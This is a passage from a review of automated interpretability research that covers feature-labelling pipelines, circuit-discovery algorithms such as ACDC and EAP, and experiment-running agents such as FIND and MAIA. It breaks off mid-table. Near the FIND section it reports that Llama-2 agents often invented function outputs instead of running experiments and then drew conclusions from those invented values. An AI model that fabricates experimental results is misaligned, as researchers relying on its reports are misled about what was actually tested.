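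Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of adding this information to a pipeline. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. A language model ends with a matrix, *W*, that turns its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. VocabProj applies the same matrix to the feature's own direction, *v*:

token scores = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model itself uses before the matrix. The explainer gets the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label from them.

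The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages while holding the feature at a high activation, and records which tokens' scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, which estimates the feature's direct contribution to the output, TokenChange also picks up effects that pass through later layers.

To test whether a label described a feature's effect on the output, the researchers had the model write text while they amplified that feature, and then each of two random features. A judge model had to pick the text that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On one set of SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on top-activating examples, 57% with VocabProj labels and 55% with TokenChange labels. The input test checked whether sentences written to fit the label activated the feature more on average than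 neutral sentences, and here the ranking reversed. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the labels from top-activating examples passed, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The input test is lenient, since one activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass.

Combining all three sources of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, and increased the probability of words about war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", an explanation that neither gives alone. The output-side labels also helped the researchers find text that activated some features thought to be "dead" because nobody had found an input that activated them.

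Paulo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a score based on interventions. Features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects on the output that were easier to describe. A poor score in an input-only pipeline can therefore mean that the feature is better described by its effect on the output than by the inputs that activate it. Adding output effects to the pipeline corrects this with the same preset calculation for every feature, so nobody has to decide which features need it.

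### Training a model to write the labels

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, still give the explainer a single attempt at each label, but they train it to write better labels. The program inserts the feature's direction into the explainer's internal state, in place of a word in the prompt, and the explainer describes the feature without reading any example passages.

The researchers first train the explainer on 10,000 to 40,000 existing labels from Neuronpedia so that it learns the basic task. The explainer then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand further features. Another model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and a program measures the highest activation that any of them produces. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer and a weaker one the rejected answer. A training method called direct preference optimisation then makes the explainer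 more likely to write labels like the preferred ones. The researchers do this twice, and the improved explainer writes the candidates for the second round.

He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on 300 unseen features per layer. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, SAEExplainer scored 58%, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels and between 54% and 56% for labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (GPT-5's figure is lower, 52.5%, in a significance test on the same layer.) Most of the improvement came from the first round of activation feedback, which added 26 points to the score the explainer had reached by learning from existing labels. This training allowed a small explainer to slightly outperform much larger models. SAEExplainer also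 led GPT-5 by six points in describing effects on the output, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

The reward favours labels that name one strong trigger over labels that cover everything the feature responds to, because a label needs only one text with a very high activation to win. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They acknowledge the trade-off between maximising activation and describing the feature's meaning more broadly.

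In one of their examples, SAEExplainer labelled a feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text with several such titles produced an activation of 12.4, four times the highest on record. GPT-5 had labelled the same feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced no activation. These results rule out GPT-5's label, but they don't show whether film titles matter. The natural next test would be a sentence that uses the word outside a title, such as "she hates Mondays", but the pipeline has no stage for follow-up tests.

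SAEExplainer learns from experiments during training but runs none when it labels a feature, so labelling is fast once training is complete. On one high-end graphics processor, each training round takes about an hour for the smaller models, and preparing the candidates for each preference round takes another three to four hours. Researchers have to train a new explainer for each target model, and it has to come from the same model family so that their internal dimensions match.

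### What the same tests for every feature can cover

Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200. Scoring now costs more than labelling, since fuzzing and detection together would cost about $12,600 for the same features at their prices. Even so, a research group can afford to label all of a model's features and set aside those with low scores.

Fixed stages also let researchers change one thing and measure the effect. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers in OpenAI's explainer prompt with the plain text of each excerpt followed by a list of its most active words, which made the prompt less than half as long. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the new prompt raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 it made no significant difference. In a similar comparison, Paulo and colleagues found that asking the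 explainer to reason step by step was slower and hardly improved the labels. These comparisons are informative because every feature goes through the same tests in both versions, though the scores also depend on which model does the scoring.

How many features the pipeline can label depends on the dataset. In the largest set of Gemma features that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens of web text, so the pipeline had no passages from which to label them. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1%. The explainer also receives only 32 tokens at a time, so the researchers expect it to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

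More data and longer passages would fix those gaps, but in the "Hates" and television examples, the passages raise a specific doubt that only a new input can settle. A pipeline can include a general search for counterexamples, as OpenAI's did, but it cannot add a kind of experiment that its designers left out. OpenAI also notes that its labels describe a correlation between text and activations without explaining the mechanism behind it, so even a high-scoring label may fail on unfamiliar text. To find that mechanism, researchers have to trace which components feed the neuron and which use its output.

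## Finding circuits with an algorithm

Tracing a mechanism by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. A researcher finds the components that directly affect the output, then the components that feed those, and so on back to the prompt. Conmy and colleagues saw this routine in several published circuit studies and wrote ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to carry it out.

The search runs over edges, which are the connections between components. Each attention head or MLP layer in a transformer reads a running total, computes something from it and adds the result back, so any component can directly influence any later one. To patch the edge between two components, a program changes the earlier component's contribution only in the copy of the total that the later one reads.

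### How ACDC works through the graph

People set up the search. For Greater-Than, the task of continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", they make five choices:

1. They collect prompts that bring out the behaviour, in this case 100 sentences of the same kind.
2. They write corrupted prompts that don't bring it out. In "The war lasted from 1501 to 15", almost any two digits would give a later year.
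3. They choose the units of the graph, such as whole heads and MLP layers.
4. They choose a metric for how far the output has moved.
5. They set a threshold, τ.

ACDC then runs the corrupted prompts once and stores every activation. It starts at the output and takes the edges that lead into it one by one, from the latest layers to the earliest. For each edge, it substitutes the stored activation, runs the original prompts and applies a rule:

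delete the edge if D(circuit without the edge) − D(circuit so far) < τ

D is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the full model gives one of them a probability of 90%. A circuit that gives that token 85% has a D of about 0.01, and one that gives it 55% has a D of about 0.3.

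If the rule doesn't delete the edge, ACDC restores it. After testing every edge into the output, ACDC moves back to the next component and tests its incoming edges. When a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so the rule deletes its incoming edges too.

ACDC tests each edge on the graph left by earlier deletions, so the result for one edge depends on which others it has already removed. This makes ACDC a rule-driven search rather than a fixed list of experiments, which would test every edge on the intact model.

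### Two edges that back each other up

Suppose τ is 0.02, and edges A and B carry the same information. Deleting either one alone worsens the score by 0.01, because the other still carries the information, but deleting both worsens it by 0.30.

| Order | First test | Second test | Edge in the final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | D rises from 0 to 0.01, so ACDC deletes A | D would rise from 0.01 to 0.30, so ACDC keeps B | B |
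| B, then A | D rises from 0 to 0.01, so ACDC deletes B | D would rise from 0.01 to 0.30, so ACDC keeps A | A |

A fixed list of tests on the intact model would record 0.01 for each edge. A researcher who applied the same threshold to the results would delete both edges and lose 0.30. ACDC avoids this mistake, but its circuit contains only one of the two edges and doesn't show that the other does the same job.

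Conmy and colleagues confirmed the problem in a tiny transformer with two heads, either of which was enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the head it tested first and kept the other. The order also mattered in a language model trained on ordinary text. When the model had to complete a repeated name ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"), the researchers got better circuits by testing each layer's heads in ascending order instead of their usual descending order.

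An extra rule could look for backups by deleting each kept edge in turn and, each time, restoring the previously deleted edges one by one. The Greater-Than result below has 68 kept edges and nearly 32,000 deleted ones, so this would take about 2.2 million more tests.

Another weakness is that the threshold limits the effect of each deletion but not the total effect. Thirty deletions with an effect of 0.01 each can add up to 0.30 without any of them exceeding the threshold.

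### The result on Greater-Than

In 2023, ACDC reduced GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges to 68 on the Greater-Than task, with the threshold τ set to 0.01585. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. This was good evidence that a program could do the patching. However, the manual circuit has 262 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used for comparison, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. Some of the remaining edges may not belong in the circuit, since Conmy and colleagues expect manual circuits to include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

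The result also depended on which metric ACDC used. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and scored how well it separated the edges of the manual circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence but 0.46 with the task's own metric, the probability of later years minus the probability of the other years.

The replacement values mattered just as much, and no setting was safe to use for every task. For two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 when it used values from corrupted prompts. On a task about completing Python documentation, zeros gave worse results than corrupted prompts.

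ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has attention heads like this in its circuit for the indirect-object task, in which it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". ACDC found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included heads the human researchers had not reported.

On the Python task, by contrast, ACDC improved on the manual analysis. It found where one head belonged in the circuit. The researchers had left that head out at first and added it later to improve performance.

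### Estimating every edge at once

Testing edges one at a time is slow. Exact patching takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*), so testing 32,000 edges on 100 prompts takes 6.4 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. For an edge with activation *a* and a metric *M*:

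estimated effect = (*a* on the corrupted prompt − *a* on the clean prompt) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

The last term is the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric changes when *a* changes slightly. If patching would move an activation from 2 to 5, and the metric falls by 0.1 per unit, the estimated effect is 3 × −0.1 = −0.3. For an activation with many numbers, the program multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds up the results.

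One backward pass, a calculation also used in training networks, gives the gradients for all edges at once. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. For 100 prompts, that is 300 passes instead of 6.4 million.

The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. Networks are full of units that stop responding beyond a certain point, and there the assumption fails. A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, measures the gradient at several points between the two prompts and takes the average:

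estimated effect = (*a* on the corrupted prompt − *a* on the clean prompt) · average of ∂*M*/∂*a* over *K* blends of the two prompts

The methods can be compared on an idealised pair of backups, two inputs *x* and *y* that feed a unit whose output is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*). The output is 1 on the clean prompt, where both inputs are 1, and 0 on the corrupted prompt, where both are 0. If only one input is 0, the output is still 1.

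| Method | Effect of *x* | Effect of *y* | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, each edge on the intact model | 0 | 0 | neither |
| ACDC, testing *x* first | 0 | 1 | *y* |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | neither |
| EAP-IG, with many steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | both |

EAP misses both inputs because small changes to them don't affect the output when *x* and *y* are both 1. EAP-IG also measures the gradient where both inputs are below a half. Small changes do affect the output there, and the method gives the two inputs equal credit. Although EAP-IG is an approximation, in this case it finds inputs that exact patching of single edges cannot, because it changes both inputs together between the two prompts.

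### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding circuits on four tasks and four language models. They score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that it reproduces when every edge outside it carries the values from a corrupted prompt:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit))

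Here *m* measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to the corrupted prompt. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit under test, the faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

To avoid judging a method on one threshold, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two summary scores, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between the faithfulness and 1 over this range, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

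| Method | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

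EAP-IG did only slightly better than plain EAP on average, scoring 0.068 against 0.075 over the eleven combinations of model and task, but it did best overall. Without the indirect-object task on Qwen, EAP would be slightly ahead.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few prompts, because the method is so slow. They also point out that the effect of removing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together, which is why the method fails on the backup pair.

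Later work has mostly refined the gradient step or combined several estimates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) each modify the usual backward pass and test the change on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components whose effect on the behaviour was unstable.

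### The same search on different prompts

A faithful circuit may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change when the prompts do. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. As a provisional standard, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8.

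Part of the variation comes from the models themselves. When the researchers measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a typical edge varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

The researchers' own choices can matter even more than the prompts. On Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues ran two versions of EAP-IG on the same Llama model. The versions combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement values. One found a circuit of 10 edges and the other a circuit of 28, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%.

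Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace part of the problem to the phrasing of the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts written from several sentence templates. The circuits formed two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, but they averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase prompts for this task.

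Wu and colleagues also propose a correction to EAP-IG, called CEAP. EAP-IG gives every gradient along the way the same weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

estimated effect = sum over steps of (∂*M*/∂*a* at the start of the step) · (change in *a* during the step)

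When Wu and colleagues drew new prompts from the same templates, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG and were about as faithful. But circuits still differed between templates, because a better estimate of the circuit for one kind of sentence doesn't describe the circuit for another.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they ran ACDC 75 times on five models from the Pythia family. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D … A B C", with the right token, and only the tokens changed, from rare to common. The circuits had different edges and were larger for rare tokens, so the models seemed to have specialised mechanisms.

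The researchers then tested each circuit on the kinds of token that had not been used to find it. Edges that ACDC had found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms, so they could have detected one here. For this task at least, ACDC had chosen arbitrarily between edges that could replace each other, as in the example of A and B. Wu and colleagues' two groups might reflect different mechanisms or the same kind of substitution, and we cannot tell which from low overlap alone.

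The way researchers test a circuit can hide such substitutions. Many studies test a circuit with every outgoing edge of its components, including edges the search deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with using only the selected edges.

They advise running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes edges that were selected by chance, but it doesn't reveal backups. If A and B back each other up and ACDC always tests A first, every run may delete A and keep B, producing a stable circuit that leaves out half of the mechanism.

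The same caution applies to high stability figures. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits in image classifiers and proves that these circuits withstand limited changes to the dataset. In 40 runs with different random seeds, the overlap between circuits stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable kinds of image. That rules out one source of noise, but another circuit might still work equally well.

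For some purposes, the exact edges hardly matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B to find directions for changing the model's behaviour. Circuits found from two different samples of prompts had an overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The directions were nearly the same, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical, and they changed the behaviour by similar amounts. The method averages over many features, so replacing a few makes little difference. A researcher who wants to explain how the model produces the behaviour cannot average in this way.

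### What people still decide

People still choose the corrupted prompts, and that choice limits what a whole search can find, just as it limits a single patching experiment. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt for the indirect-object task replaces a name with a random one, the search looks for whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random name.

The metric is easy to choose when a task has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, but other behaviours have no such pair. One example is anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) had to choose a metric and check that the metric tracked anchoring before looking for a circuit.

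Measuring faithfulness at ten sizes makes for a fair comparison between methods, but someone who wants to study a particular circuit still has to set a threshold for how large it should be.

People also decide how finely to divide the model. ACDC normally treats an attention head as one unit for the whole prompt. On the Python task, one head does different jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues note that ACDC's output cannot separate them. In a study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", the researchers divided the prompt by hand, giving five tokens their own units and grouping the rest. They could then use ACDC to show that an MLP layer in the middle of the model is important at the word "is", well before the model has to produce the pronoun.

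This works when every prompt has the same layout, but in ordinary text the subject may be the second token of one sentence and the ninth of another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a schema, a list of the parts that the prompts have in common (such as the subject or the verb), and to mark those parts in each prompt. An extended version of EAP then scores edges separately for each part. The resulting circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignore position. The language model makes a choice that a person would otherwise have to make, but the method is still a pipeline because the model does not choose which edge to test next.

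Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), do not require a corrupted prompt. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of sparse features. For a single prompt, a program calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and removes the weakest links. People must then interpret the features and group related ones. Because the graph describes the substitute, they must also check the main findings by intervening in the original model.

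A circuit still needs an explanation after an algorithm finds it. ACDC's output for Greater-Than, for example, was only a list of 68 edges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes explaining circuits as still largely manual.

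## Agents that choose their own experiments

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so researchers can't easily tell whether an agent has investigated one well. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having language models investigate 2,275 functions that the researchers wrote themselves. The agent chooses inputs and sees the function's outputs, but it cannot see the code.

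### Functions with known descriptions

| Type | Number | Example | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1,000 | the absolute value of *x* | noise, two functions combined, or a stretch of wrong values |
| Strings | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | 70% combine operations, such as reversing a word and replacing "a" with "b" |
| Concepts | 200 | high values for words about road transport | 60 respond to either of two concepts |
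| Facts | 75 | a country's capital | 50 return "undefined" for one group, such as countries in South America |

The concept functions are the most like neurons. Each one uses another language model, Vicuna-13B, to estimate how likely a word is to be related to a hidden concept, and returns a number between 0 and 1. This number averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for other words, so an agent that tries a relevant word usually gets a clear signal.

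One published run, with GPT-4 as the agent, shows the whole process. The hidden concept was road transport.

| Round | Words GPT-4 tried | Highest values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13 |
| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 |

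After the first round, "car" could have meant machines, metal objects or transport. The second round suggested transport but not aircraft, and the third ruled out boats. GPT-4 then proposed "ground transportation", tried five more vehicles and gave "ground transportation vehicles" as its final answer. This was slightly too broad. A train is also a ground vehicle, but its value of 0.13 suggested that rail didn't count, and GPT-4 never tried "tram" or "railway" to check.

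In another run, GPT-4 collected good data but misread them. The function's value was 9.7 for low numbers and 0.7 for high ones, with a steep drop between about 4 and 8. After two rounds of widely spaced inputs, GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50. Halving the range repeatedly would have taken far fewer tests, but GPT-4 could submit many inputs at once, so testing them all took only one round. The results included 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7. GPT-4 reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0, although it had already measured 9.7 at 0.

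### How FIND marks the answers

For numeric functions, the agent also writes code that imitates the function. A program compares the agent's version, *g*, with the real one, *f*, between −128 and 128:

error = average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / average of *f*(*x*)²

An error below 0.1 counts as a success. For the misread function, the error is about 0.04 if the test points are evenly spaced, so the code passes even though it puts the drop in the wrong place. The error is small because the code matches the function everywhere else. Even by this lenient standard, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33% of numeric functions.

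A second model tests each written description by using it to pick which of three examples came from the function. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The two wrong examples come from other functions chosen at random, so a vague description is often enough to pick the right one. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on this test, but its code matched the real outputs for only 23% of the functions.

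The test penalizes missed exceptions especially lightly. For a function that gives the capital of every country outside South America, only two of the ten questions involve South American countries. Schwettmann and colleagues report that agents failed to find the exception in almost all cases, even though the prompt included an instruction to look for one. Agents still scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without.

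A preset list of inputs would have helped here. When the range of wrong values in a numeric function is bounded on both sides, it is 5 to 20 units long, so a random input between −128 and 128 has a 2% to 8% chance of landing in it. A pipeline could test every fifth number for every function, which takes about 50 inputs and puts at least one in every such range. An agent could choose the same inputs, but it might not do so every time.

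### Ten starting examples

Schwettmann and colleagues also tested the concept and fact functions with a single-pass baseline, in which the model saw only the function's outputs for ten preset inputs. Two inputs were related to the function and eight were not, and all came from human-made lists. The baseline was named after MILAN, the image-labelling pipeline, but it used the same language models as the agents. In a third version, the agent started with the same ten inputs and could then run its own tests.

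| Model | Concepts: agent alone | Concepts: ten inputs only | Concepts: ten inputs, then agent | Facts: agent alone | Facts: ten inputs only | Facts: ten inputs, then agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

On concepts, GPT-4 did much worse when it chose all its own words than when it had no choice. If every description were either right or no better than a guess, a score of 0.56 would mean that GPT-4 had identified about a third of the concepts, and 0.89 would mean about 84%. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that the agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". For a function that represents arachnids or *The New York Times*, these words all give values close to zero, so the agent learns only what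 the concept isn't and has no clue where to look next. Two relevant words solve this problem, and for a real neuron, a search for top-activating examples provides them.

The second and third versions use the same model and starting evidence, so comparing them better shows what further experiments add. For GPT-4, further experiments added nothing on concepts but raised the score on facts from 0.74 to 0.92. This is probably because two related words are nearly enough to identify a concept, while a pair such as "France" and "Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city". GPT-3.5 gained less on facts, and the larger Llama-2 model gained almost nothing on either type.

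However, the agent also saw more data than the baseline, so a preset list of thirty inputs might have produced some of the same improvement. FIND does not include that comparison.

The weakest models often failed to run any experiments. Llama-2 frequently made up the function's outputs. In one case where the hidden concept was journalism, it invented values of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car", then concluded that the function responded to physical objects. On average, the Llama-2 agents exchanged only 1.4 messages with a function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4. A model can't skip the experiments and make up outputs in a pipeline where a program runs the tests and passes on the results.

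Schwettmann and colleagues found that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. They consider the benchmark a test of abilities that an interpretability agent needs, but they don't consider good performance on it proof that an agent can explain a real network. The agent also can't look inside the functions, whereas researchers studying a real network can inspect and change its internal components.

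### MAIA's tools

The next step was to give an agent real neurons and better tools. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which studies image models. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. MAIA writes a short Python program for each experiment and gets the results before writing the next one.

The program can pass any list of images to the neuron. For each image, it gets back the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with the responsible region highlighted. MAIA can also use these tools:

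- **Dataset exemplars** returns the 15 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that activate the neuron most.
- **Image generation** uses Stable Diffusion to make new images from MAIA's written prompts.
- **Image editing** changes one part of an image, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt.
- **Description** asks a new instance of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, to describe the highlighted regions or say what several images have in common.
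- **The log** stores the results that MAIA chooses to save. Later experiments cannot use anything that MAIA leaves out.

MAIA's designers decided what its tools do and wrote one rule about when to continue. If the new images activate the neuron less than a threshold based on the dataset exemplars, an instruction to keep experimenting appears in the log. MAIA decides everything else, including which tool to use first. It often starts with the dataset exemplars, which the unaided agents in FIND did not have.

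MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA's work on one neuron. The dataset exemplars showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible triggers. All three appear together in photographs of people in suits, so the exemplars alone couldn't show which of them activated the neuron. MAIA generated and edited images to test each one. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation increased.

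The face already had a chin and an expression, so neither could explain the increase, provided the editing tool changed nothing else. This one experiment doesn't show whether the neuron would respond to a bow tie without a face. A researcher could test that by putting the bow tie on something other than a person. Rott Shaham and colleagues give a similar example, in which MAIA tries a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

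### Labels for 300 real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA label 100 neurons in each of three image models: ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. MILAN labelled the same neurons from preset images. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons by hand, using the same tools as MAIA. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for a difficult one.

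A good label should predict which new images activate the neuron. GPT-4 took each of the three labels for a neuron and wrote prompts for seven images that should activate it and seven that should not, making 42 prompts in all. Another instance of GPT-4 then matched each label with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. Finally, the researchers generated the images and measured the neuron's activations. These are the averages for the best-fitting images, as Rott Shaham and colleagues give them in the first version of the paper:

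| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts (a quarter of the neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on average in all three models, but most of the difference came from a few layers. In ResNet-152, almost all of it came from the 30 neurons in the last group of layers, where MAIA averaged 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. In the four earlier groups, the two methods' averages were within 0.05 of each other, so MAIA's experiments made little measurable difference there. In DINO, a single layer of 25 neurons accounted for more than three-quarters of the difference.

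The test can only compare labels with each other, because all the prompts come from the three labels. If every method misses something that activates a neuron, the test images probably won't show it either. MAIA may also have had an advantage because the test images were generated, like many of the images it had experimented on, while MILAN works from photographs.

### Synthetic neurons

To compare labels with a known answer, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons from software that finds a named object in an image. The simplest respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. Some respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. A neuron's activation is the software's confidence that the object is there.

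Paid judges compared MAIA's and MILAN's labels for a neuron with its true description, and chose MAIA's as the better fit in 73% of trials. The concept names in the true descriptions came from human annotations compiled by MILAN's creators, so the choice of concepts is unlikely to have disadvantaged MILAN.

Judges also preferred MAIA's labels to the human experts' in 53% of trials, but this is best read as a tie. The experts labelled only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21, and with ten judges for each, that makes roughly 210 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points, while the published margin is only a tenth of a point.

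The synthetic neurons also cover only things the software can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that it cannot imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. Such neurons are harder to name, and choosing experiments well might matter more for them.

### Taking tools away

The researchers then had MAIA label real neurons again with some tools missing. One version could look at dataset exemplars but not generate images, and the other could generate images but not see exemplars. Both produced usable labels, though neither matched the full system's average. As in FIND, the best approach was to start with known examples and then test new ones.

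The source of the images mattered more in some models than in others. In the neurons used for this test, the average activation on the best-fitting images was:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Stable Diffusion images | DALL-E 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

Using DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator than Stable Diffusion v1.5, improved the results for ResNet-152 and CLIP but not for DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA's tools limit it more than its ability to use them, but the DINO results do not support this. The experiment also changed only the tools. To learn how much MAIA's own choices limited it, they would have had to keep the tools the same and change how it chose its experiments.

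### Neurons that respond to the background

Another test used Spawrious, a dataset of generated images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed is deliberately paired with a particular kind of background, such as snow or a beach, and in the test images the pairings change. A model that has learned to identify breeds by their backgrounds will therefore make mistakes on the test images.

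The researchers trained a small image model, ResNet-18, on this data. They used ℓ1 regularisation, a standard statistical method, to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its last layer. MAIA investigated each of the 50 and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed whatever the background. Its prompt described the difference between selective and spurious neurons and the kind of images involved, but not which backgrounds went with which breeds. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the neurons MAIA kept, using the same data with its misleading pairings.

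They compared the result with other ways of choosing neurons, as Rott Shaham and colleagues report:

| Selection of neurons | Number | Training data for the selection or classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | misleading | 0.731 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 50 | misleading | 0.779 |
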